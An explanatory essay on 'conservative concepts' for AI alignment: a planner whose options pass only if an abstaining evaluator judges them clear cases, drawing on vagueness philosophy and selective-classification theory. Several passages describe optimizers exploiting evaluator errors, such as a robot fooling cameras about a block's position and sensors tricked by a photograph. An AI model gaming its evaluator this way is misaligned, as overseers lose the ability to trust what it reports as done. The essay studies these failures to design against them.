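# Optimizers that steer toward clear cases of human concepts, with an evaluator that abstains on borderline ones

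## What is the proposal, and what failure is it meant to prevent?

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, a conservative concept is a rule for recognizing a kind of thing (a smile, a burrito, a screwdriver) that covers the known examples and as little else as possible. In the mid-2010s, several researchers proposed such concepts as a safety component for AI systems that search for ways to reach a goal. In the resulting design, a planner searches for options and an evaluator judges whether each one is a clear case of the concept. The evaluator may decline to judge, and the system acts only on options that the evaluator accepts. If this works, a system told to make burritos makes ordinary ones, however widely it searches. The main doubt is that a planner that searches hard enough may find options that the evaluator wrongly accepts.

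### How search goes wrong

A machine-learning system usually learns a concept from examples that people have labelled positive or negative. On new cases much like the examples, its labels tend to match people's. The learned concept becomes less reliable when a process searches a huge space for whatever scores highest under it, because the result may look nothing like the examples.

The standard illustration grew out of a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he suggested building simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result as the values of far more intelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked whether such a machine would class a tiny picture of a smiley face with a smiling human, and whether the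 galaxy would then fill with molecular smiley faces. The same amount of matter makes many more molecular smiley faces than smiling people, so a system that maximizes the number of smiles does best by making the smallest thing it counts as a smile.

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the story contradictory because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that telling two things apart is easy but doesn't determine which of them falls under the concept, and that the training data don't determine it either. If the positive examples are three smiles and the negative ones are frowns, cats, a boat and a car, a concept that includes molecular smileys fits the labels just as perfectly as one that excludes them.

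A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways to sort them into positive and negative. Each new labelled image only halves the number of sortings that still fit, so any feasible training set leaves a vast number of them. The system's inductive bias, its built-in preference among rules that fit, picks one out. This preference is typically for simple rules.

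Hibbard was right that a capable machine could distinguish a smiley from a human face, but that ability doesn't help if the machine's values were fixed earlier and count both as smiles. The evaluator therefore has to use this distinction to limit what the system is allowed to do.

### What a conservative concept adds

Yudkowsky set out the remedy in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a website for crowdsourced explanations. The page begins with a guessing game in which someone has a class of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. At least four rules fit all seven answers.

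| Rule | How many numbers it accepts | Largest number it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many | None (9^999 qualifies) |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 | 19 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7 | 19 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 | 19 |

"All odd numbers" is the simplest rule. It corresponds to the concept that lets in molecular smileys, because it accepts −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the examples except being odd. The last rule only memorizes the examples. The two in the middle are conservative because they are simple enough to accept new numbers but narrow enough to keep them close to what the person approved. The seven answers don't determine how much extra complexity to accept for a narrower rule, so "conservative" describes a range of rules.

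Memorizing also has a practical drawback. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from MIRI, describes a hypothetical system given scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If it uses the simplest concept of a screwdriver, it may produce extremely tiny ones because they are cheap to make. If it uses the narrowest possible concept, it can't make any screwdrivers, because it can't reproduce any of the originals to the precision of the scan.

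Yudkowsky's burrito problem is to get an AI to make a burrito that really is one and is safe to eat. Suppose the system is shown five burritos and five other things, none of them poisoned. The simplest rule that separates the two groups need not include "and not poisonous". Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples might teach the system to avoid botulinum, but perhaps not ricin, and adding ricin might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. People would have to think of every poison in advance. With a conservative concept, the system must instead make a burrito that is like the five positive examples. None of those contains poison, so a poisoned burrito would be unlike them even if nobody had listed that poison.

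A reader of the Arbital page asked whether this was just a classifier that tries to avoid false positives, and another commenter wrote down a loss function that weighs a false positive a hundred times as heavily as a false negative. Yudkowsky resisted the description. It falls short because a penalty on false positives acts only on negatives that are in the data. If nobody supplied a burrito containing radioactive I-131, such burritos add nothing to the loss, however large the penalty. Conservatism therefore has to restrict what the rule accepts where there are no labels.

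Similarity in the arrangement of atoms is a bad measure of whether something is "like the first five". A commenter on Jessica Taylor's *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, an earlier post on the burrito problem, noted that most arrangements of atoms near a given burrito would be toxic. The examples can also share accidental features. In 2017, Armstrong imagined training burritos that all have the same level of radioactivity. A rule that stays close to those examples would exclude normal burritos, but it could treat burritos containing nanomachines as merely improbable if some of the examples had metal in them.

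The concept also has to apply to the right kind of thing. Two burritos can produce the same camera image when only one of them is poisoned, so a conservative concept of burrito images can't rule out the poisoned one. The concept Arbital proposes therefore covers the things in the world that caused the images. In Taylor and colleagues' sandwich example, a printed photograph in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale and a person tricked into pressing the approval button would produce the expected reading on every sensor. They suggest comparing situations by the future observations predicted for each, since moving the camera would expose the photograph. A system that had shut itself inside a convincing simulation would still pass that test, so they propose further restrictions to address that case.

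A commenter on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* relayed an example of this failure from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group had trained a robot to recognize when a block had been put into a slot, and then to produce what it recognized. The robot held the block where the cameras saw it as in the slot, though it was far away. Adding data on the robot's joint positions apparently fixed the problem. Most evaluators in use judge an image or a text, so the gap between a record and what it depicts matters for them too.

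### Planner and evaluator

Conservatism is a way to draw the line around the clear cases, but it doesn't cover what the system should do with an option it cannot classify. The design takes that part from work on ambiguity.

In a well-known, possibly apocryphal parable, the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network classified every held-out photograph correctly but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests, because all the original tank photographs came from cloudy days and all those of empty forests from sunny ones. Both "tank" and "cloudy" fitted the data. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* calls for a system that notices when more than one concept fits and finds out which one the person meant. Taylor and colleagues describe one mechanism, in which the learner keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible, commits to a label only where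 all of them agree, and otherwise outputs "don't know". Such a learner would output "don't know" for a tank in sunshine. They also suggest that this ability to identify ambiguity could be used to define a conservative concept, as the set of instances the system considers unambiguously positive.

Put together, the design runs as follows.

1. People supply examples of the concept, and the evaluator learns from them.
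2. The planner searches for options and ranks them by a payoff, such as low cost or speed.
3. The evaluator answers yes, no or abstain for each option the planner puts forward.
4. The system carries out the highest-ranked option that got a yes. If none did, it does not act.

A no and an abstention both block the option, but operators can take an abstention as a sign that more information might change the answer. The evaluator is meant to answer yes only for core cases, those to which competent users of the concept would plainly apply it if they knew all the relevant facts. In a borderline case, such users would hesitate or disagree even with all those facts. A yes to any option that is not a core case is a false acceptance.

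### Filter or target

A system can use a learned concept in two quite different ways, and much of the disagreement about conservative concepts arises because people have different uses in mind.

The design above uses the concept as a filter. The planner maximizes the payoff $u(x)$ over the options $x$ that get a yes from the evaluator. An option that passes easily gets no advantage over one that barely passes.

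The concept is a target when the system maximizes the concept itself. The system might search for the object that the evaluator scores highest. Taylor and colleagues call this the naive approach, and they object that it leads to strange edge cases that the training examples represent badly. Adding some of these cases to the training set, with correct labels, still leaves others. The system might instead try to bring about as many instances of the concept as possible, as Hibbard's machine does with smiles.

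Even a perfectly learned concept can fail as a target. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky supposes that a machine has learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles. It would behave well while weak, when pleasing its programmers was the only way to get smiles. Once powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles. These would all be genuine instances of the concept, and the mistake is trying to produce as many as possible. Using the concept as a filter avoids this mistake, provided that the payoff is worth pursuing and the concept covers everything that makes an option acceptable.

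A commenter on Arbital suggested making the thing most likely to be a burrito, which need not be the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky was not convinced that this was equivalent to drawing a narrow, conservative concept. If the negative examples are stale burritos and the positive ones are fresh, a system that maximizes its certainty may keep moving away from staleness, past any freshness a real burrito has. It might also find an odd object whose appearance makes its model of human judgment suddenly certain. A filter does not reward that extra certainty.

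When the evaluator serves only as a filter, the payoff still determines which of the passing options the optimizer picks. Stuart Russell, whom Taylor and colleagues quote, observed that an optimizer whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often drive the others to extremes. If the filter ignores size and the payoff rewards cheapness, the optimizer produces the tiny screwdriver. A filter's danger therefore depends on whether the payoff happens to favor features that the evaluator gets wrong, whereas an optimizer that uses the evaluator's score as its target searches directly for whatever raises that score.

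### How the proposal developed

The first technical versions date from 2015, and *Learning a concept using only positive examples* was online by July of that year. Taylor's running example was a nanofactory that prints burritos. Let $b$ be a distribution learned from real burritos and $f$ the distribution from which the factory draws. Taylor measured the "unnaturalness" of $f$ by the largest value of $\log_2 (f(x)/b(x))$ over all burritos $x$. If that value is $k$, then $f(x)$ never exceeds $2^k b(x)$, so the expected harm from a printed burrito is at most $2^k$ times that from a natural one, however harm is measured. This guarantee weakens quickly as $k$ grows, since 20 bits of unnaturalness allow roughly a millionfold increase. Taylor acknowledged that a strict limit on unnaturalness might stop the factory from printing anything, because any new way of making burritos yields burritos that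 were improbable under the old ways.

Abstention arrived in October 2015 with *conservative classifiers*, a post whose stated worry was a moral classifier, trained on ordinary problems, that has to rule on tiling the universe with smiley faces. The system either uses the classifier's answer or aborts, for instance by asking a human. Suppose that relying on the answer to question $x$ has an unknown cost, and that this cost averages at most 1 over the training distribution $p_{train}$. Let $p_{test}$ be the distribution of questions the system expects to meet. The goal is to keep the expected cost of relying on the classifier below some limit $d$ for every possible cost function. The worst cost function puts all its weight on the question that is most over-represented relative to training, which means that the system may use the answer to $x$ with probability at most

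$$\min\left\{1,\; d\,\frac{p_{train}(x)}{p_{test}(x)}\right\}.$$

With $d = 1$, a question a million times more common in use than in training gets an answer one time in a million. In theory, this suits a planner well, because the more firmly the planner settles on an unusual option, the higher $p_{test}$ is for that option and the less the system relies on the classifier there. But the analysis assumes that the system's decisions do not affect which questions come later, and this fails if the planner learns from refusals.

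The Arbital page on conservative concepts existed by March 2016, and the MIRI agenda followed the same year, with one section on conservative concepts and another on identifying ambiguity. Arbital also covered conservative planning, which keeps to familiar kinds of steps, and the option of flagging doubtful steps to a person. Michael Cohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) took up the related case of a system that, in new situations, does something known to be safe, such as deferring to a human.

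In a March 2016 comment on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether the concept needed separate work. Christiano thought it hopeless to rely on the AI extending "burrito" to new cases as people intended. But if "burrito" means whatever some real, runnable burrito-identifier would accept given enough time, a learner rewarded by that identifier already has an incentive to stick to definite burritos, and no one has to build in the conservatism. Yudkowsky asked in reply whether this assumed a tamper-proof rating machine that could detect poisons unknown to its builders. The crux seems to be how trustworthy the identifier is. Christiano's shortcut works to the extent that it can be trusted, while the planner-evaluator design is for an identifier that is only fairly good and can partly identify where it is weak.

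### Three ways to fail

The concept may have no clear core. Competent people who knew all the facts might still disagree about most of what a planner could come up with. Taylor and colleagues were unsure what a reasonable conservative concept was, or whether such concepts form a natural kind.

Abstention helps only when the evaluator's confidence is low, and the evaluator may be confidently wrong. For example, a network that has learned to detect cloudy skies instead of tanks will confidently classify a photo of an empty forest under cloud as containing a tank.

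The planner may also find the evaluator's errors, even rare ones. Arbital concedes that a conservative concept might still contain dangerous instances for a strong optimizer to pick out. In the guessing game, suppose the person had primes in mind and the evaluator learned "odd numbers from 3 to 19". The evaluator is wrong about 9 and 15, two of the nine numbers it accepts, so a random choice among the nine is wrong 22% of the time. A planner that maximizes the number of divisors picks 15 every time. It needs no knowledge of the evaluator to do this, because its goal favors numbers with more than two divisors, which the person's concept rules out and the evaluator's allows.

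## Do human concepts have a clear core to aim at?

The planner-evaluator design needs clear cases to choose from, and there is good evidence that everyday categories have them. In *Principles of Categorization*, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch reports that people overwhelmingly agree on how clear an example of a category something is, even when they disagree about where the category ends. She borrows Wittgenstein's comparison to two neighbors who normally know whose land they are on without knowing exactly where the boundary runs.

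Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, studied what makes some members of a category clearer examples than others. They took 20 items from each of six categories, such as fruit, furniture and vehicles, and had 400 students list the items' attributes, with 20 students per item. They gave each attribute one point for every item in the category that had it, then scored each item by adding up the points for its attributes. These scores correlated strongly with earlier ratings of how typical each item was. But four of the six categories had only one attribute common to all 20 items, and the other two had none, so the clear cases evidently don't get their status from a shared definition.

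Among the vehicles, the car ranked as most typical and the elevator as least typical. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, people disagree with one another about whether an elevator is a vehicle, and even the same person answers inconsistently.

Typicality is not the same as membership, though. Rosch notes that English speakers will say a penguin is "technically" a bird but won't say it of a robin. Yet nobody who knows the facts doubts that penguins are birds, so the core is wider than the set of typical cases. An evaluator that accepted only typical birds would wrongly refuse penguins, but the design can tolerate that. A bigger problem is that the students judged familiar things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* suggests that borderline cases are especially likely among unfamiliar things, because people don't develop criteria for cases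 they have never needed to decide. A planner that searches widely will find many unfamiliar things.

### Clear for what purpose?

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) considered a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. He held that "vehicle" must have a core of settled meaning, which plainly includes a car, but that it also has a penumbra of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and airplanes. People keep inventing things that have some features of the standard case and lack others. Someone then has to decide whether the rule covers them, because neither the facts nor the meaning of the word settles the question.

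Hart also described a judge who decides badly by picking out a few features of a standard vehicle (it runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself) and treating them as the definition. That judge has to count an electric toy car as a vehicle and exclude bicycles. A learner that had seen only cars could easily arrive at the same rule, which stays close to the standard case but not in the respects that matter for a park.

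Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, had little quarrel with the penumbra but denied that language alone fixes the core. He asked whether a Second World War truck in perfect working order, mounted on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, would fall in the core or the penumbra of a rule against vehicles in the park. As Schauer (2008) points out in *Vehicles in the Park*, the truck would plainly count as a vehicle in ordinary talk.

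His other example is a law against sleeping in railway stations. One defendant was waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train and dozed off sitting upright. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrested him before he fell asleep. Only the passenger was asleep, but the lawmakers had the other man in mind. *The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context*, an essay that compares alignment with law and other fields, makes a similar point about a statute in one of Fuller's fictional cases. The statute imposes death on anyone who willfully takes another's life. Taken literally, it would require the executioner's death too, but nobody reads it that way.

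Fuller still thought that many cases were easy. A noisy car has to stay out of the park whether the ban is meant to keep the place quiet or to protect people out walking. For Fuller, a case is easy when the answer is the same however one describes the rule's purpose. That leaves a core to aim at, but it is the core of "vehicle, for the purposes of this ban". People who train an evaluator therefore have to show it what is acceptable for a particular use. If they show it examples that merely share a name, it may learn to accept a truck mounted as a war memorial as a clear case of a vehicle, or to penalize a passenger who dozes off in a station where sleeping is banned.

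### Two accounts of what makes a case clear

Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) gives an account of vagueness with much the same structure, with ways of making a word precise in place of Fuller's purposes. Fine treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Suppose someone introduces the word "nice" for numbers and stipulates only that every number above 15 is nice and no number below 13 is. This leaves open whether 13, 14 and 15 are nice. One could complete the meaning by choosing a cutoff, and each completion that respects the stipulations is an admissible precisification. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this view supervaluationism.

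Let $P$ be the set of admissible precisifications of a concept $F$, and let $F_p$ be the things that count as $F$ under precisification $p$. The core is then what all these sets share:

$$\text{core}(F)=\bigcap_{p\in P}F_p .$$

The number 20 is in the core of the concept "nice", but 14 is not. A learner that commits to an answer only when all its remaining hypotheses agree similarly separates clear cases from the rest.

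One of Fine's arguments bears on evaluators that give each concept a score. If a blob of color is on the border between pink and red, it is unsettled whether the blob is pink and whether it is red. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes both apply to the blob. A system that gave "pink" and "red" half a point each could not derive this from the scores alone, and would also need information about how the two boundaries move together.

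Under this formula, the core depends heavily on which precisifications $P$ includes, and adding one can shrink the core but never enlarge it. Nobody has a list of the admissible precisifications of "burrito", and Fine allows that "admissible" may itself be vague.

Timothy Williamson defends a very different view, epistemicism, on which vagueness is a form of ignorance. On this view, there is a grain whose removal turns a heap into a non-heap, but we can never know which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains that the boundary depends on the whole pattern of how speakers use the word, which nobody can survey, so our knowledge of it is inexact. Inexact knowledge needs a margin for error, so we can know that something is blue only if things that differ from it very slightly are blue too. Closer to the boundary, a person who calls something blue may be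 right, but only by luck.

Suppose a pile is a heap when it has at least $k$ grains, and the judge's margin for error is $m$ grains. The judge can know that a pile of $n$ grains is a heap only if $n-m\ge k$. Piles with at least $k$ but fewer than $k+m$ grains are therefore heaps that the judge can't know to be heaps. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, argues that this margin-for-error principle doesn't hold for inexact knowledge where the relevant quantity is the same in all nearby possibilities. A designer can still keep a margin as a precaution without relying on a general theory of knowledge.

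On both Fine's and Williamson's views, a careful judge can affirm some cases and should hold back on others. They disagree about whether there is a hidden fact of the matter in the second group, but that matters less to the designer than the point they share.

### Where does the core end?

The sorites paradox, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the 4th century BC, makes it hard to say where any vague concept stops.

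1. A million grains of wheat make a heap.
2. If some number of grains makes a heap, then one grain fewer also makes a heap.
3. So 999,999 grains make a heap, then 999,998, and so on down.
4. So one grain makes a heap.

Abstention seems to avoid this problem, because the evaluator can accept large piles, reject tiny ones and decline to judge those in between. Wright (1992), in *Is Higher Order Vagueness Coherent?*, shows how a word like "definitely" stops the argument. We can replace step 2 with the weaker claim that no definite heap sits right next to a definite non-heap. One grain is definitely not a heap, so two grains are not definitely a heap. But it doesn't follow that two grains are definitely not a heap, so we can't repeat the step for three.

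But the same argument can be made about "clearly a heap". A million grains are clearly a heap, and taking away one grain never seems to turn a clear heap into a doubtful one. It would follow that one grain is clearly a heap. Some step must be wrong, but again nobody can say which. "Clearly a heap" seems to have borderline cases of its own, and so does "clearly clearly a heap", a phenomenon called higher-order vagueness.

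In 1923, Bertrand Russell considered something very like an abstaining evaluator. One might try to make language precise by applying no word in its penumbra, the range of borderline cases, he wrote, "but unfortunately the penumbra itself is not accurately definable" (quoted in Wright 2010, *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*). An abstaining evaluator has to act as if the penumbra were accurately definable. Suppose it judges piles of grains one at a time, starting at a million grains and removing one grain each time. If it gives each pile a fixed answer, there will be a last pile before its first abstention. Nothing in the meaning of "heap" favors that pile over the next one, so where the evaluator starts abstaining is partly a choice.

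Some philosophers deny that the hierarchy exists. Wright calls it an illusion and rejects the picture of endless buffer zones, each there to soften the edge of the last. He discusses John Foster's artificial concept of a pearl, which has borderline cases without the hierarchy. A thing is a pearl if it has a certain composition and appearance and formed naturally in an oyster, and nothing without that composition and appearance is a pearl. Artificial pearls fall in between, and both edges of the in-between group are sharp. Diana Raffman, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observes that people don't ordinarily talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" for the same reason they avoid repeating "know", which is that the result is confusing, though still meaningful.

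A designer doesn't need to settle this. Fine considers treating anything that smacks of being borderline as a clear borderline case, but finds the method unsatisfactory for language. He objects that we may be unable to say how many rounds of "definitely" it takes, and that our intuitions run out after the second or third. These objections matter much less to someone who is only choosing which piles a machine may use. Suppose the machine accepts piles of 10,000 grains or more. Any pile that people would argue over is presumably far smaller, and so is any pile whose borderline status they would argue over. The choice of 10,000 over 9,000 is arbitrary, but its only drawback is that the machine rejects some piles that are clearly heaps.

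The margin has to stay where the designer put it. On Scott Soames's account in *Higher-Order Vagueness* (2003), speakers have some discretion over unsettled cases. When someone applies a vague word to such a case and the others go along, the word comes to cover that case and everything suitably similar. If operators approve an option near the boundary and the evaluator learns from their approval, the boundary moves outward, and the next approval can move it again. If the planner keeps proposing such options and the operators keep approving them, together they carry out a sorites argument in which each step seems harmless.

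A margin also needs a direction in which cases get clearer. For heaps, that direction seems to be more grains, but adding grains eventually stops making the case clearer. At about 40 milligrams a grain, $10^{29}$ grains of wheat would weigh two-thirds as much as the Earth. Gravity would pull them into a ball, which people probably wouldn't call a clear case of a heap.

### Typical cases and extreme ones

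The clearest members of a category tend to be average ones. Rosch reports that typical members lie near the average on measurable attributes such as size, so the most typical cat is of ordinary size, with no exaggerated features. Rosch and Mervis found that typical members also share the fewest attributes with contrasting categories. Among existing animals these two properties go together, so the most typical cats are also unlike dogs. But a search over possible objects can find ones with only the second property, by exaggerating whatever distinguishes cats from dogs until the result is extremely unlike a dog and not much like a cat.

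A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose an evaluator learns about burritos from one measurement, freshness, written $x$. The rejected (stale) examples are normally distributed around 0 and the approved (fresh) ones around 2, both with standard deviation 1, and there are equally many of each. The evaluator's log odds that a new item is good are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{bad}\mid x)}=2(x-1),$$

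which rise without limit as $x$ grows. A perfectly typical good burrito, at $x=2$, gets a probability of 88%. An item at $x=10$ gets more than 99.99999%, although it lies eight standard deviations from the average good burrito and items like it are about $10^{-14}$ times as common among good burritos as typical ones are. If the evaluator abstains whenever it is less than 99% sure, it refuses the typical burrito. It accepts only items above $x=3.3$, which means roughly the freshest tenth of good burritos and everything beyond them. Abstaining on low confidence is thus no guarantee of staying in the core. The evaluator also has to check that the item resembles the approved examples.

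This is the worry behind Yudkowsky's stale burritos, his objection to making whatever is most likely to be a burrito. Christiano (2016), who had suggested doing so, granted that it needs a good probability distribution over what "burrito" means, but thought that Yudkowsky's narrow concept needed one too. Yudkowsky allowed that the proposal might work if the mixture included the hypothesis that something too fresh isn't a burrito. He wrote that with enough imagination about hypotheses, fitting all of them well might amount to conservatism. He wasn't confident of this, and suspected that building in conservatism directly might be easier for systems not far above human ability. In the toy calculation Yudkowsky seems to be right, since the evaluator wouldn't infer an upper limit on freshness from the two groups of examples unless it already considered one possible.

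Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life* (2018) extends the point to whole concepts. Grip strength and arm strength correlate closely, but the person with the strongest grip usually isn't the person with the strongest arms. Alexander argues that concepts such as happiness and moral goodness work the same way. In ordinary circumstances, a satisfied life is much the same as a life full of pleasant feelings, so people can use "happy" for both and rarely notice. But a world that maximized satisfaction might have almost nothing in common with one that maximized pleasant feelings. In Fine's terms, the two ways of making "happy" precise agree on ordinary lives and disagree at the extremes, so the extremes fall outside the core. An evaluator will abstain there only if it represents both versions.

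Sometimes the evaluator can't find out which version of a concept people meant, because they never meant either. In everyone's experience, the same body and the same memories have always gone together, but John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. Locke concluded that the two men had switched bodies, materialists say that they switched psychologies, and W. V. O. Quine thought that past usage fitted either answer. In the example of the tanks photographed on cloudy days, people knew that they meant tanks, but in Locke's example there may be no intended meaning for the evaluator to ask about.

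### Vague, disputed or hidden

An evaluator might abstain because the concept is vague, because people disagree about it, or because the evaluator lacks a relevant fact. Only the first two reasons concern the concept, and each of the three calls for a different remedy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates relative borderline cases, which further inquiry could settle, from absolute ones, which no inquiry could settle. A mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. If she is still in doubt, she can turn to a weight-for-height chart, though it doesn't account for muscle. The doubt comes from the concept of obesity only when every possible method would leave the question open. She can't then justify answering yes, just as someone who learns that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" is no longer justified in believing that it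 is seaworthy.

People also often disagree because they have different conceptions of the same concept. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) notes that "harmful" can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm, among other things. Two people who label the same text differently may each be applying their own conception consistently, and asking which harm they mean would explain the difference. Even after they settle on emotional harm, borderline cases remain, because that conception is vague too. Asking them to label the text again later could help to distinguish different conceptions from vagueness. People who keep to their answers probably have different conceptions, while those who contradict themselves, as they do over elevators, are more likely dealing with a vague one.

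The poisoned burrito is a clear case with a hidden fact, since anyone who knew about the poison would refuse it at once. But people who judge it from a photograph will confidently agree on the wrong answer. An evaluator that learned to abstain wherever its human labelers disagreed would therefore abstain on elevators but accept the poisoned burrito. A chemical test or a record of where the ingredients came from would help, but better knowledge of the concept would not.

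### Contested concepts

"Vehicle" and "burrito" are fairly easy concepts, but much of what people might want from a powerful planner involves harder ones. *The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context* lists flourishing, autonomy and rights as "thick" concepts, meaning that people can usually recognize an instance but can't write down a rule for doing so. According to the essay, this definition isn't quite right, since for some of these concepts people can't agree on the instances either.

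Under Fine's formula, such a concept could still have a core. Flourishing can be conceived as pleasure, as getting what one wants, or as developing one's abilities. A child who recovers from malaria, goes back to school and makes friends is doing better on all three conceptions. A person kept in permanent drug-induced bliss does well on pleasure but badly on developing their abilities. If the evaluator counts only these three conceptions, the child's recovery is in the core of "doing better" and the bliss is not.

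The size of the core depends on which conceptions of flourishing are counted. An ascetic, for example, may hold that comfort and friendship distract people from what makes a life go well. If the evaluator has to satisfy every conception anyone has ever held, the core may contain very little, or perhaps nothing. Leaving the ascetic out is a moral or political decision, which the designer can't settle by collecting more labelled data. Even with a choice that leaves a larger core, that core probably consists mostly of familiar improvements, such as curing a disease or ending a famine. The evaluator would have to abstain on most plans for an entirely new way of life, including some that people would have welcomed.

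## What does an abstaining classifier guarantee when nothing is optimized against it?

Suppose for now that no planner is searching, and options reach the evaluator at random from the reference distribution, meaning the distribution of cases its builders trained and tested it on. The theory of abstention in this setting is old and fairly complete. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), C. K. Chow worked out the best way to abstain in 1957, both when each abstention carries a fixed penalty and when there is a limit on how often the classifier may abstain. El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the subject its current name, selective classification, in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010).

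A selective classifier has one part that assigns a label and another that decides whether to release that label or abstain, usually by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. In the planner-evaluator design, an option passes only if the evaluator labels it yes, so the important questions are which options get a yes and how many of those are core cases.

### When is a yes worth the risk?

Let $p$ be the probability that an option is a core case, given everything the evaluator can observe about it. A false acceptance costs $L$, an abstention costs $c$, and a correct acceptance costs nothing. Accepting the option then has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$, while abstaining costs $c$ for certain. Accepting is at least as good when

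$$(1-p)L\le c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p\ge 1-\frac{c}{L}.$$

With $c=1$ and $L=100$, the evaluator should accept only if $p$ is at least 0.99. At $p=0.95$, accepting has an expected loss of 5, five times the loss from abstaining. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes this policy, known as Chow's rule.

The textbook version treats both kinds of mistake alike. If a wrong yes and a wrong no each carry a penalty of 1 and an abstention carries 0.2, the classifier answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that the penalty for abstaining must be below 0.5 in this version, because guessing at random incurs an average penalty of 0.5. An evaluator that guards a planner needs a much higher bar for yes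 than for no. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, assume a similar asymmetry for a system that checks scientific claims, with the largest penalty for wrongly supporting a claim, a smaller one for wrongly refuting it, and none for abstaining. But with no penalty for abstaining, Chow's rule would set the bar at 1, and the system would support only claims that were certain. A designer therefore has to penalize abstention or require a minimum number of answers.

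The penalty for abstaining can be hard to set. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a self-driving car that hands control back to its driver. The designer could instead set a maximum error rate and accept as many cases as possible, or set a minimum number of acceptances and make as few errors as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both problems, like Chow's, can be solved by ranking the cases by expected loss and accepting those below a cutoff, with only the position of the cutoff differing.

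### Why the probabilities have to be right

Chow's rule assumes that $p$ is the true probability, but a real evaluator only has an estimate. Its estimates are calibrated if 99% of the options it scores 0.99 are core cases, and likewise for every other score. Suppose an overconfident evaluator gives 0.99 to a group of options, but only 90% of them are core cases. The rule accepts them all, because at a true probability of 0.99 accepting would be no worse than abstaining, but at the costs above each acceptance from this group costs 10 on average.

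The estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere, only accurate enough to put each option on the correct side of the cutoff. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, an evaluator with a cutoff of 0.8 makes the same decision whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A cutoff of 0.99 is harder, because the evaluator has to distinguish a 1% chance of error from a 2% chance. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off once the estimated probabilities contain errors. In that case, Hendrickx and colleagues prefer to set the cutoff from measured rates of true and false positives.

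Calibration alone doesn't make an evaluator useful. If 20% of options are core, an evaluator that scores every option 0.2 is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which ones are core. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that a correction that changes the scores but keeps their order leaves the same cases in the top-scoring tenth. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, temperature scaling, the most common correction, made the probabilities more accurate but barely improved the classifier's choice of when to abstain. Averaging five separately trained networks reordered the cases and helped most.

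Calibration also holds only on average over the reference distribution. The evaluator that judged burritos by freshness alone was perfectly calibrated for its mixture of fresh and stale burritos, even though it was nearly certain about absurdly fresh items. Such items are so rare in the mixture that they hardly affect calibration.

### Coverage and false acceptances

Two numbers describe how an evaluator performs on a given distribution. Coverage is the share of options it accepts, and the false acceptance share is the fraction of those acceptances that are not core cases:

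$$\text{coverage}=P(\text{accept}),\qquad \text{false acceptance share}=\frac{P(\text{accept and not core})}{P(\text{accept})}.$$

Take an evaluator that judges 10,000 options drawn from its reference distribution.

| True status | Options | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| Borderline | 3,000 | 30 | 1% |
| Clearly outside | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,231 | 12.3% |

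The evaluator's coverage is 12.3%. Of its 1,231 acceptances, 31 (about 2.5%) are false. All but one of these are borderline cases, and the other is clearly outside the concept.

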